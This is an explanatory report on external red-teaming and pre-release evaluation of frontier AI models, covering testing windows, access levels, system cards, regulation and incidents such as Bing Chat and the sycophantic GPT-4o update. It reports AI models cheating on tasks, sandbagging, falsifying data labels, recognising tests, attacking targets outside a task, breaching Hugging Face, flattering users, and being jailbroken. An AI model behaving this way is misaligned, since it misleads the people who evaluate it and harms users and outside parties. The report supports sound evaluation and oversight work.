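The figures don't show a steady decline. METR's testing windows have grown since early 2025, from about a week to two or three weeks, but the UK AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and only three working days with its successor. GPT-4's six months is a poor baseline because it covers the whole testing period, while most of the later figures cover one outside group's share. Many developers also never say how long outside testers had, miclchen warns.

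The documents and press reports on GPT-4o seem to conflict. OpenAI gave outside red-teamers versions of the model from early March 2024, about ten weeks before its launch. But a source quoted by Windows Central said that OpenAI "planned the launch after-party before knowing if it was safe to launch". Both accounts could be true if OpenAI didn't test the final version until just before the launch.

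The windows look short by the standard of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). After GPT-4o, GPT-5 is the only model in the table that clearly met this standard. METR received access four weeks before release, though the testing took three weeks.

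Competition makes it harder for developers to give testers more time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 eight weeks after Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.6 ten weeks after that, so a test of 20 business days would have taken 40% to 50% of the time between releases. Starting the test earlier would avoid some of the delay, but testers would then have a less finished model.

### What testers can do with a short window

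According to Charnock and colleagues, outside testers with one to three weeks can run existing benchmarks and try basic prompts and attacks. This is usually enough to find obvious weaknesses, but it rarely leaves time to design a new test, build tools suited to the model or repeat a test that went wrong.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which would have given users access to the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the repair, but the institute couldn't verify the fix because it couldn't properly test the final configuration. Six hours may be enough to prove that a safeguard is weak, but a team that wants evidence of its strength has to attack the repaired version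 for much longer without breaking it.

Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time to develop. Anthropic had given it one version of the model 12 days before launch and a second version two days after the first. Declining was probably more useful to readers than reporting a hurried test that found nothing, since readers could easily mistake such a result for evidence that the model was safe.

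Testers' accounts in the press suggest that the number of days they get with a model can overstate how much testing they can do. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some evaluators said they now had days instead of weeks with a model. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testing groups, and the developer limits how many requests it accepts, so they reach the limit quickly and can't run large tests before the release.

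METR needs 1,368 runs for a full measurement, at six runs for each of its 228 tasks. Finishing in ten business days would require about 137 runs a day, which a low limit on requests could easily make impossible. In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which it called preliminary, METR used five tasks and drew most of its evidence from difficult, lengthy work.

The kind of access may matter even more than the time. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels:

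- With black-box access, testers can send prompts and read the answers, and sometimes the model's reasoning.
- With grey-box access, they can also do things like fine-tune the model on their own data or see the probability of each possible next word.
- With white-box access, they can examine and change the model's internal activity.

In Taylor's sandbagging experiment, the testers did not recognise one of the two sandbaggers until they could train the models. Testers who can fine-tune a model may therefore learn more in a day than others do in weeks of prompting.

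Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving testers deeper access. Testers could leak trade secrets, reconstruct details of the model's design or misuse a version without safeguards. Each arrangement also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving testers temporary accounts and appointing one person to coordinate the work. Their view seems reasonable, but it rests mainly on practice in other industries rather than trials with AI companies.

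Testers can also run short of time for reasons unrelated to developers. In 2025, METR evaluated several models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba without either company's involvement. It spent only about one workday per model on elicitation, even though no release date was approaching, and warned that better scaffolding might have brought out much more capability. Small organisations have few staff, and a longer testing window helps them only if they have people available to use it.

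### When the tests themselves are out of date

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that a shortage of good methods is a separate problem from a shortage of time and access. METR had unusually deep access, including to the model's unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also provided a guide to its own scaffolding and answered a questionnaire about risk. METR still couldn't get a robust measurement because the model cheated so often on the tasks. Another month with the same tasks would probably have produced more cheating and a similarly wide range of estimates.

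Companies face the same difficulty with their own models. Cisco, a maker of networking and security products, told Axios that it had built a new internal benchmark because it had no better way to measure its latest security models. Its chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, described "a crisis in benchmarking". He said that if every model scores 95% on a test, the developers may be training on it. In that case the score wouldn't measure how well a model handles problems it hasn't seen.

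Harder tests can be very expensive. A client asked Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws, known as zero-days. Canal told Axios that to do this responsibly, his team would have to buy information about the flaws on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Each zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a benchmark with 40 would cost $2 million to $4 million. The test would also lose much of its value once somebody published the flaws, because a model could then look up the answers.

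One leading AI company dismissed the problem and told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet. This would save money, but it would mean using software that other people depend on to test a model that may be capable of dangerous hacking. Canal sells evaluations, so he has an interest in describing them as difficult and costly. His account still fits METR's experience, and Kinniment and colleagues also complain in the title of their November 2026 report that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

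Short testing periods make it harder to replace outdated methods. A team that already has a suitable test may need only a few days to run it on a new model. If the model can defeat the test, the team has to write another one and may run out of time.

### Dependence on developers' goodwill

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks testers face short windows, limited access and costly benchmarks because developers can choose whether to let outsiders test unreleased models. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. A tester who publishes a damaging report or complains about a deadline may worry about losing access to the next model. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the British government's system is also voluntary, though its AI minister has declined to rule out a law.

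METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it free access to their models and tokens to run them, as METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would cover only confidential information, and that the review changed none of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

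Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the Claude Opus 5.5 evaluation before METR approved the final text. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had more access for this project but faced heavier restrictions. It could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

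This reason is plausible, since the most useful evidence about a company's research methods is also what its rivals would most like to see. But the redactions leave readers unable to check METR's reasoning, though METR could at least tell them that it had redacted material and describe the general subject. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that publishing more can't solve this problem, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation. It proposes giving deep, secure access to independent auditors, comparable to those who check companies' financial statements.

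Testers' public statements are harder to interpret because testers depend on developers. Organisations that want access again have a reason to be polite, so their complaints may understate the problem. Testers who speak anonymously are freer to criticise, but readers can't tell how much they saw or whether they have a grievance. Evaluators who call for more testing also tend to earn their living from it. The most reliable evidence is probably an admission against the speaker's interest, such as Anthropic's remark that it had given testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 "fairly short notice".

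### Microsoft's red team

A company's internal red team doesn't depend on another company for access, but it still has trouble keeping up with the amount of testing needed. Between 2021 and October 2024, Microsoft's team carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that purely manual testing became impractical because there were more products to test and more things that could go wrong with each.

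The team built PyRIT, a free toolkit that writes variations of prompts, runs attacks and scores the answers. The testers say it helps them find serious weaknesses faster. They still rely on people to choose what to test and to judge specialised answers. Language models can recognise hate speech fairly well but are less reliable judges of medical advice or instructions for weapons.

Even a simple question can take a lot of human work. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without mentioning their gender. They generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the genders by hand. They needed many images because one picture of a male boss would have been almost no evidence of how often the generator showed bosses as men.

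Some of the failures testers find are easy to fix. One video-processing product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. A specially made file could make it reveal the company's internal resources. The product's engineers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. Failures in the language model itself are harder to remove, and Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete".

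Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. Safety training can make such a prompt harder to find but can't rule it out. The team therefore aims to make attacks cost more than they are worth to the attacker. For Microsoft's Phi-3 models, testers and developers worked in repeated rounds of attack and repair, since each repair could create a new weakness. The team hopes that hidden instructions in emails and web pages will eventually be mostly under control, though still present, as the buffer overflows of the early 2000s are now.

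If they are right, no testing window would be long enough to find everything. A longer one is still worthwhile if the extra weeks are likely to reveal something that would change the release decision. Microsoft's paper is little help in estimating this, because it describes selected cases and doesn't report how many failures turned up early, late or after release.

### The people who do the work

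*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes testing as a job done by several groups, with different pay and different freedom to speak. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues work at Microsoft Research, but their essay draws on their earlier studies and the published literature rather than on inside information or a new survey.

Permanent employees have job security and often understand the technology, but they may not be free to refuse an assignment or discuss their concerns in public. Outside experts can bring knowledge the company lacks. Some receive model credits, contacts or prestige instead of money. Companies also send testing to contractors, often overseas, whose workers tend to have less protection and job security. Volunteers at public events choose to take part, but they depend on the organisers for support and on the companies to act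 on what they find.

The work can be distressing. A tester might have to imagine how a sex trafficker would use a chatbot, write the messages and then read the replies closely enough to judge how harmful they are. One red-teamer described the job's unofficial motto as "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Gillespie and colleagues warn of moral injury, which is distress from acting against one's own moral code, even for a good purpose.

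There is little direct research on how common psychological difficulties are among red-teamers. One study found that they face difficulties similar to those of content moderators, some of whom have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. The experience may be worse for red-teamers because they have to invent the harmful requests themselves, while moderators mostly review what other people have produced. Bullwinkel and colleagues also want red teams to have mental health support and ways to step back from upsetting material.

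Support is useful only if people feel able to use it. A worker with a demanding quota or an insecure contract may avoid seeing a therapist, and a non-disclosure agreement can discourage complaints about working conditions. Gillespie and colleagues point out that people who need help don't always ask for it. They mention organisers who judged a red-teaming event safe because nobody had used the therapists on call.

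These conditions could affect the quality of testing as well as the testers' health. People who find a subject unbearable may spend less time on it or leave, so the most disturbing material may be tested least well. Nobody seems to have measured this. Automation could reduce exposure to disturbing material, but Gillespie and colleagues worry that companies would then spend less on the wellbeing of the remaining testers, who would also be less visible to the public.

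### Ways to gain testing time

OpenAI's main reply to its critics was that automated tests take less time. Dreadnode's agent gives this some support, since it ran hundreds of attacks in about three hours. But a program that sends thousands of prompts is of little use to an outside group with a tight limit on requests. Automation also saves little time when testers first have to work out how to measure a new ability.

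Developers can also release a model in stages, so that testing continues while only a few people have access. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered the model to "trusted partners" on 26 June 2026. Earlier that year, Anthropic had withheld Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, from general release. OpenAI used a weaker version of this approach for GPT-5.5, releasing the model to the public but reserving the most dangerous cybersecurity help for vetted users.

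Keeping the whole model from the public limits the harm from an undiscovered jailbreak. Restricting only some of its uses offers less protection because a jailbreak may remove the restriction, and the UK AI Security Institute had found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Staged release gives testers more time only if they keep their access and the developer is willing to halt the rollout when they find a problem. When GPT-5.6 Sol appeared, Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable to the public because of a US export-control directive. Such a delay gives outside testers more time only if the company gives them access during it.

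Some evaluators want to start testing before a model is finished. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote in a post that Axios quotes, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He argued that a capable model with harmful aims could do damage during training or the developer's internal tests. The week before the Axios article, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

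METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) makes a similar argument by comparing AI models with other products. Crash-testing a car before it goes on sale works well because the main danger is to the people who will use it, but an AI model can be dangerous while only its developer has it. Testing during training would also relieve some of the pressure of a launch date and let developers change course before spending the whole training budget. But the model keeps changing during training, so early results may not apply to the final version, and outsiders would need access to some of the company's most closely guarded work. Chan supports earlier testing and tighter isolation, but he told Axios that neither solves the underlying problem of securely containing something much smarter than its makers.

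As a compromise, METR has tried looking ahead from one finished model to the next. When it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it also asked whether small further improvements could become dangerous by automating AI research or letting a model operate beyond human control. It judged this unlikely. Three months later, METR could treat GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had no critical changes in design or training, as a low-risk step forward instead of starting its evaluation again. Charnock and colleagues likewise think lighter access may be enough for minor updates.

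Letting one assessment cover later models saves time as long as each new model is only a little better than the last. METR's central estimate of the 50% time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours and 42 minutes. Seven months later, its usual method gave 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, about four times as long, but METR didn't trust that figure. An assessment that covers small improvements can be out of date within a few releases, and testers need a reliable measurement to know when that happens.

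## What system cards disclose and what laws require

Outsiders can't watch most red-teaming, so they have to judge it by what developers publish. Feffer and colleagues looked at what developers had published by early 2024, when governments were starting to write red-teaming into policy. They searched for reports and news stories and compared six exercises: tests of Bing Chat by Microsoft, GPT-4 by OpenAI, Gopher by DeepMind, and two early versions of Claude by Anthropic, plus the DEF CON challenge. They also surveyed 104 research papers.

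The six exercises differed in purpose, target, setting and the decisions that followed. Crowdworkers and DEF CON participants spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers reported six or seven months of testing. All six exercises found harmful behaviour, but none led the developer to hold back the model. Only three came with published examples of that behaviour, and it was often hard to tell whether the developer had fixed it.

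A search for reports and news stories is unlikely to find a model that a company quietly abandoned, which weakens the finding about release decisions. The finding about disclosure doesn't have this problem, because if even the best-publicised exercises left out examples and fixes, the others probably revealed less.

Of the 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues classified, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaked private data. Feffer and colleagues think the disputed harms get too much attention. Their classification is debatable, since they count bomb-making instructions as a disputed harm.

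Feffer and colleagues say that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to security theatre (measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer), because the public definitions of red-teaming are too vague for anyone to know what a developer has done. They don't dismiss red-teaming, which in all six cases revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, and they allow that companies may do it well in private. They propose a list of questions for developers to answer, such as why the team chose one vulnerability over others, how much risk is acceptable, and who is responsible for the fix.

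*AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a Data & Society policy brief by Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023), tries to identify which jobs suit red-teaming. Red-teaming works best when everyone can agree that a tester has found a flaw, as when a chatbot reveals a hidden credit card number. It works badly for a quality like fairness. If a chatbot suggests different careers to a man and a woman with the same grades, people may disagree about whether the answers are unfair, and further attacks won't settle the disagreement. The brief also warns against using red-teaming as a seal of approval, or starting it without the staff and money to fix the problems testers find.

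The brief's advice to define flaws clearly conflicts with its aim of finding failures that nobody expected. The DEF CON organisers fixed all 21 tasks in advance, and Friedler and colleagues say this ruled out such discoveries. A developer probably needs both fixed tasks and open-ended exploration. A success rate suits fixed tasks, but for exploration, a list of what the testers found and where they didn't look would be more useful to readers.

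### OpenAI's account of outside red-teaming

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, give four reasons for inviting outsiders to attack a model:

- They discover new risks. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked.
- They find ways past safeguards. Testers of the image generator DALL-E got sexually explicit pictures by using "visual synonyms", and OpenAI strengthened its defences before release.
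- They know things that the company's staff don't. Scientists judged how well the o1 models could plan biology experiments.
- They make the results more credible, because they have less of a stake in the release.

The last reason is the least convincing because the testers are only partly independent. OpenAI chooses them, decides which version of the model they see and usually sets the first priorities, although Ahmad and colleagues say that outsiders can broaden those priorities.

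Their paper adds that each version of a model has a drawback for testers. Testing an early version without safeguards can reveal risks in time to influence training, but the results may be obsolete by launch. Testing the released product shows how all the safeguards work together, but by then the public is already using it. A finding in a system card is therefore hard to interpret unless the card says which version was tested.

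OpenAI also turns successful attacks into tests that it can repeat easily. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' and checked automatically whether the system refused or rewrote each one. This protects later models against known failures, but it misses the kinds of attack that the testers overlooked.

Ahmad and colleagues, who work for an AI developer, accept that red-teaming "on its own is not a panacea". A model can change after the test, publishing a jailbreak can help criminals, and early access may give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. Judging the answers also takes more expertise as models improve. They want red-teaming to come with thresholds that someone outside the company sets.

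### Two system cards from 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, answers many of the questions that developers left open in 2024. It names outside testers, describes their access and often gives the number of attempts. The table compares some of their results for Astra with those for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Tester | Access and test | Finding |
|---|---|---|
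| Apollo Research | A near-final version for three days, with visible reasoning for two of them | Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task; Sol did so in 36 of 100 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to be on by accident | Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use |
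| SecureBio | Versions with and without safety training, and two with safeguards | Astra got the highest score SecureBio had seen on a virology test, 57.8% |
| Irregular, a security company | Hacking challenges involving real software and hardware, without public internet access | Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34; neither solved any of the seven hardest |
| Gray Swan | 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads | Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts an estimated 8.5% of the time on Astra and 27.0% on Sol |

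The card includes the testers' own doubts. Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour, which look like a huge improvement, but said they were not substantial evidence either way because the testing period was short and Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. This happened in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long Astra was set to think. The UK AI Security Institute couldn't tell how far Astra's attacks depended on its suspicion that the environment was a simulation.

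OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, roughly meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Irregular had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts let Astra run for much longer, with up to 64 helper agents working on parts of the task. After 29 hours it broke into a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. The two teams attacked different targets, so their results don't conflict. Still, a developer that had only Irregular's result might have put Astra in a lower category.

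The card also shows how much a result can depend on scoring. On a 60-question test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's warning threshold of 80%. It had refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI used the higher figure as a cautious estimate of the model's knowledge. The thresholds came from OpenAI, not from a law or outside body. For some of its newer and harder biology tests, OpenAI set them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that this was difficult.

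Published counts let readers check a developer's claims. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's responses and 34 of Astra's, a reduction of 53%. If the cases are roughly independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. Astra probably behaved better on these tasks, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

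OpenAI says that before the release it encrypted stored versions of the model, extended its internal monitoring to outside customers' use of tools, and trained a stricter setting for accounts it considers risky. It also retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Six days after publication, it revised the card to stress that a test without failures doesn't show that the model is reliable elsewhere. The card also says that if Astra tried to hide its abilities, OpenAI "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

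This is far more than readers learned about the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied. But the section on safeguards is a public summary of an internal report that OpenAI's leadership used when it approved the launch. The company has a good reason to keep some details from attackers, but withholding them means that readers have to trust the company about how well the full evidence supports the decision.

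Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, relies partly on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had already judged that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, meaning risk from a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic says Opus 5 is no more capable overall and shows no new concerning alignment properties. As with METR's assessments of successive OpenAI models, relying on an earlier assessment saves effort, but any mistake in it could carry over.

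The UK AI Security Institute also tested Opus 5. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the institute's judgement that the model can attack small company networks with weak security once it has access to them. This is more useful than a statement that the model passed cyber tests, because it specifies the kind of target.

Cards from different companies remain hard to compare. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* compares two from 2025, Anthropic's 153-page card for Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's 60-page card for GPT-5. Anthropic reported how often attackers succeeded over campaigns of 200 attempts, while OpenAI reported resistance to jailbreaks in a different form. The best cards are also unrepresentative of the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for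 its work with outside testers, but gave xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failing grades overall.

### Scale's cyber results

Testing companies sometimes publish their own figures. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that Scale AI sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models in September 2026. The prompts covered eight kinds of hacking ability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

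The worst performer, a model that anyone can download, produced violations on 44% of the prompts, or about 814. The leading closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, were all below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. Because Scale gives the number of prompts, readers can estimate the uncertainty in these rates. A model with 18 violations, for example, would have a rate of 0.97%, with a 95% confidence interval reaching about 1.5%, or higher if the prompts aren't independent.

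The count also depends on a clear rule for failure. For its wider red-teaming work, Scale scores the user's request before looking at the answer, then scores how much the answer would help. When a model writes a working program that scans for security flaws, Scale rates the problem as medium if the user wanted to check their own code and critical if the user named a target. Scale also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

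However, each of the 1,849 prompts was a single message. Oathout and colleagues advise testing models as agents that write and run code, which is how attackers use them, and note that attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces. The low rates are therefore weak evidence of how the models would respond to a patient attacker with a coding agent. Scale also sells red-teaming, which gives it an interest in showing that models differ and that testing matters.

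### What counts as enough testing in law

The US executive order of October 2023 mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", usually by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. Feffer and colleagues objected that the definition didn't say which flaws the teams should be able to find, who should take part or what should happen to the results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone could learn much about how it would work in practice.

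The European Union's AI Act requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure.

| Measure | What developers must do | What counts as enough testing | Who checks |
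|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | Report red-team results for the largest models to the federal government | Guidance from NIST, with no pass mark | The Commerce Department received the reports |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Carry out and document adversarial tests, and reduce the risks they reveal | State-of-the-art methods; under the code, developers set and justify their own limits on acceptable risk | The EU's AI Office and, under the code, outside evaluators in most cases |
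| California's act | Publish a safety framework, and summarise risk assessments when releasing a model | Whatever the developer's framework promises | The state's attorney general can seek penalties |

None of these measures sets a maximum harm rate or a minimum number of attacks. This is partly reasonable, since a fixed number would soon be out of date and companies might test only enough to reach it. Developers who sign the EU code instead agree to try to bring out a model's abilities at least as well as realistic attackers could, and to guard against models that underperform on purpose. They can skip outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none.

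California's act requires large developers to report how much outside evaluators were involved, but a developer can comply by reporting that none were. Its penalties are mainly for companies that make false statements about catastrophic risks or break their own published promises, so companies have some reason to promise less.

The AI Office has stronger powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers over general-purpose models took effect only in August 2026, so Mistral's last place in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is weak evidence that the EU's approach has failed.

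Where no law requires outside testing, the developer decides who gets access to a model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute, although similar US organisations had access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic's own assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with an earlier Mythos model.

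The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex as saying that an institute in this position "has no teeth". He wants governments to make independent testing compulsory. Compulsory access would have solved the institute's problem with Mythos 5.1, but it wouldn't make the tests any better. According to the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, reliable testing before release had become harder. Models were more often telling tests apart from real use and exploiting loopholes in them, so developers might miss dangerous abilities.

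### Safety cases, audits and incident reports

Regulators and researchers have proposed several additions to red-teaming. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants and railways. For a model like Astra, the argument might run as follows:

1. The model can help with serious hacking, so its safety depends on its safeguards.
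2. The model refuses nearly all harmful requests.
3. Monitors catch most of the harmful answers that get through.
4. The company stops persistent attackers before they can combine enough answers to do serious damage.

Red-teaming can supply good evidence for the second and third steps. The fourth depends on how quickly staff act and whether a banned user can open another account, and testing the model can't establish either. Writing out the argument makes the developer notice that this step needs its own evidence. It also gives the developer a place to state how much failure is acceptable, which the laws and many test results leave out.

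A safety case can still be wrong. The people who write it usually want to release the model, and they may leave out a danger they haven't thought of. A regulator would need its own experts to attack the argument, much as a red team attacks a model.

Independent audits address the problem of trust. An auditor with secure access could read the internal report behind a system card, check that the testers had the right version, and see whether the company left out unfavourable results. This would have helped with METR's work for Anthropic, where readers couldn't see much of the most informative evidence. But like outside testers, auditors would need protection from the companies they examine. An audit also can't reveal an ability that neither the developer nor the auditor knows how to elicit.

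Incident reports can help with failures that nobody tested for, because a report from one company can give the others something new to test. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But companies can report a failure only after it has happened, and only if they notice it.

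For disputed harms like unfairness, Friedler and colleagues recommend impact assessments and public consultation. If a bank used a chatbot to screen loan applicants, an assessment could cover who would lose out and whether they could appeal. A red team might show that the chatbot treats two similar applicants differently, but the team has no special authority to decide which differences in treatment the bank should be allowed.

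## Failures and abilities that came to light outside the planned tests

Incident reports help other developers most when they explain how the original developer missed the problem. The table compares four well-documented cases and one disputed case. Their causes differ, and in one of them the tests worked.

| Case | Main cause | Who noticed | When | Would more of the same testing have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
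| Microsoft's Bing chatbot, 2023 | A use that the company hadn't fully foreseen | Users | Within about a week of launch | Not unless the test conversations were much longer |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | A known harm with no test, then a warning overruled | Expert testers, vaguely; then OpenAI | Before launch; two days after it | No, because the main tests favoured the update |
| Breach of Hugging Face, 2026 | Warnings that staff didn't act on or understand | OpenAI staff; later Hugging Face | About six weeks before the breach; days after it | No, because the behaviour had already appeared |
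| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | No miss: testing found the ability | Anthropic's testers | Before release | It wasn't necessary |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | No agreement on how serious a narrow jailbreak is | Researchers at Amazon | Within three days of release | Possibly, but it wouldn't have settled the dispute |

### Long conversations with Bing

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Microsoft (2023) later said it had used state-of-the-art methods before the release to identify, measure and reduce potential harms. The company started with a limited preview for selected people in more than 169 countries, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*.

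Bing's chatbot behaved erratically several times in one week. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* quotes Microsoft's explanation that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into unhelpful replies in a tone Microsoft hadn't designed.

Microsoft built Bing Chat as a search tool, but some people chatted with it for fun. OnMSFT's *Microsoft plans changes based on feedback for Bing Chat* quotes the company calling this a use "we didn't fully envision". Of the five cases, this one comes closest to a harm that nobody had listed. But Microsoft was describing an unexpected use, so its testers may well have considered that the chatbot could be rude without expecting anyone to talk to it for so long.

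Testers who expect short exchanges, such as a question about opening hours and then one about parking, can try thousands of them without reaching a fifteenth question. Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that most people found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A team that tried 100 conversations of realistic lengths would have had a 37% chance of including none that long, while a million real conversations would include about 10,000. Deliberately testing long conversations would have taken little effort once somebody had thought of the problem.

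Average ratings did little to reveal the problem. Users gave the chatbot's answers a thumbs-up 71% of the time during the week when the problem occurred, and 1% of conversations going badly would barely change that figure.

Microsoft responded by limiting people to five turns per session and 50 per day. In Khlaaf's terms, this was a crude operational design domain. The limits kept people away from the conditions in which the model misbehaved, but also ended the long conversations some had enjoyed.

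### A flattering update to GPT-4o

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

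Before the launch, OpenAI had checked the update in four ways:

1. It ran the model on standard sets of questions about subjects such as maths and coding, and on tests of its personality.
2. Experts on its staff talked to the model to see whether it behaved as it should.
3. Safety tests looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users, and also covered subjects such as suicide and health.
4. A small number of real users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions of a product.

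OpenAI reserves red-teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product, so it may not have red-teamed this update. The case is still relevant because the experts did much of what a red team does when it explores a model's unprompted behaviour.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for its models discourage it. Its researchers were also working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots. But none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy.

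The A/B test was unlikely to reveal that the model was too agreeable, and may have concealed it. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks helped cause the problem. The A/B test also relied partly on those ratings, and a model trained to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval. Including ten times as many users would probably have made OpenAI even more confident in the wrong conclusion.

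OpenAI had also tried many of the changes separately, and each looked beneficial. It suspects that together they weakened the training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Some of the expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". They were worried about its tone and style and didn't explicitly name sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and good results everywhere else, and it launched the update, a decision it now calls wrong. Willison thinks the company's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and the A/B test overrule the human testers.

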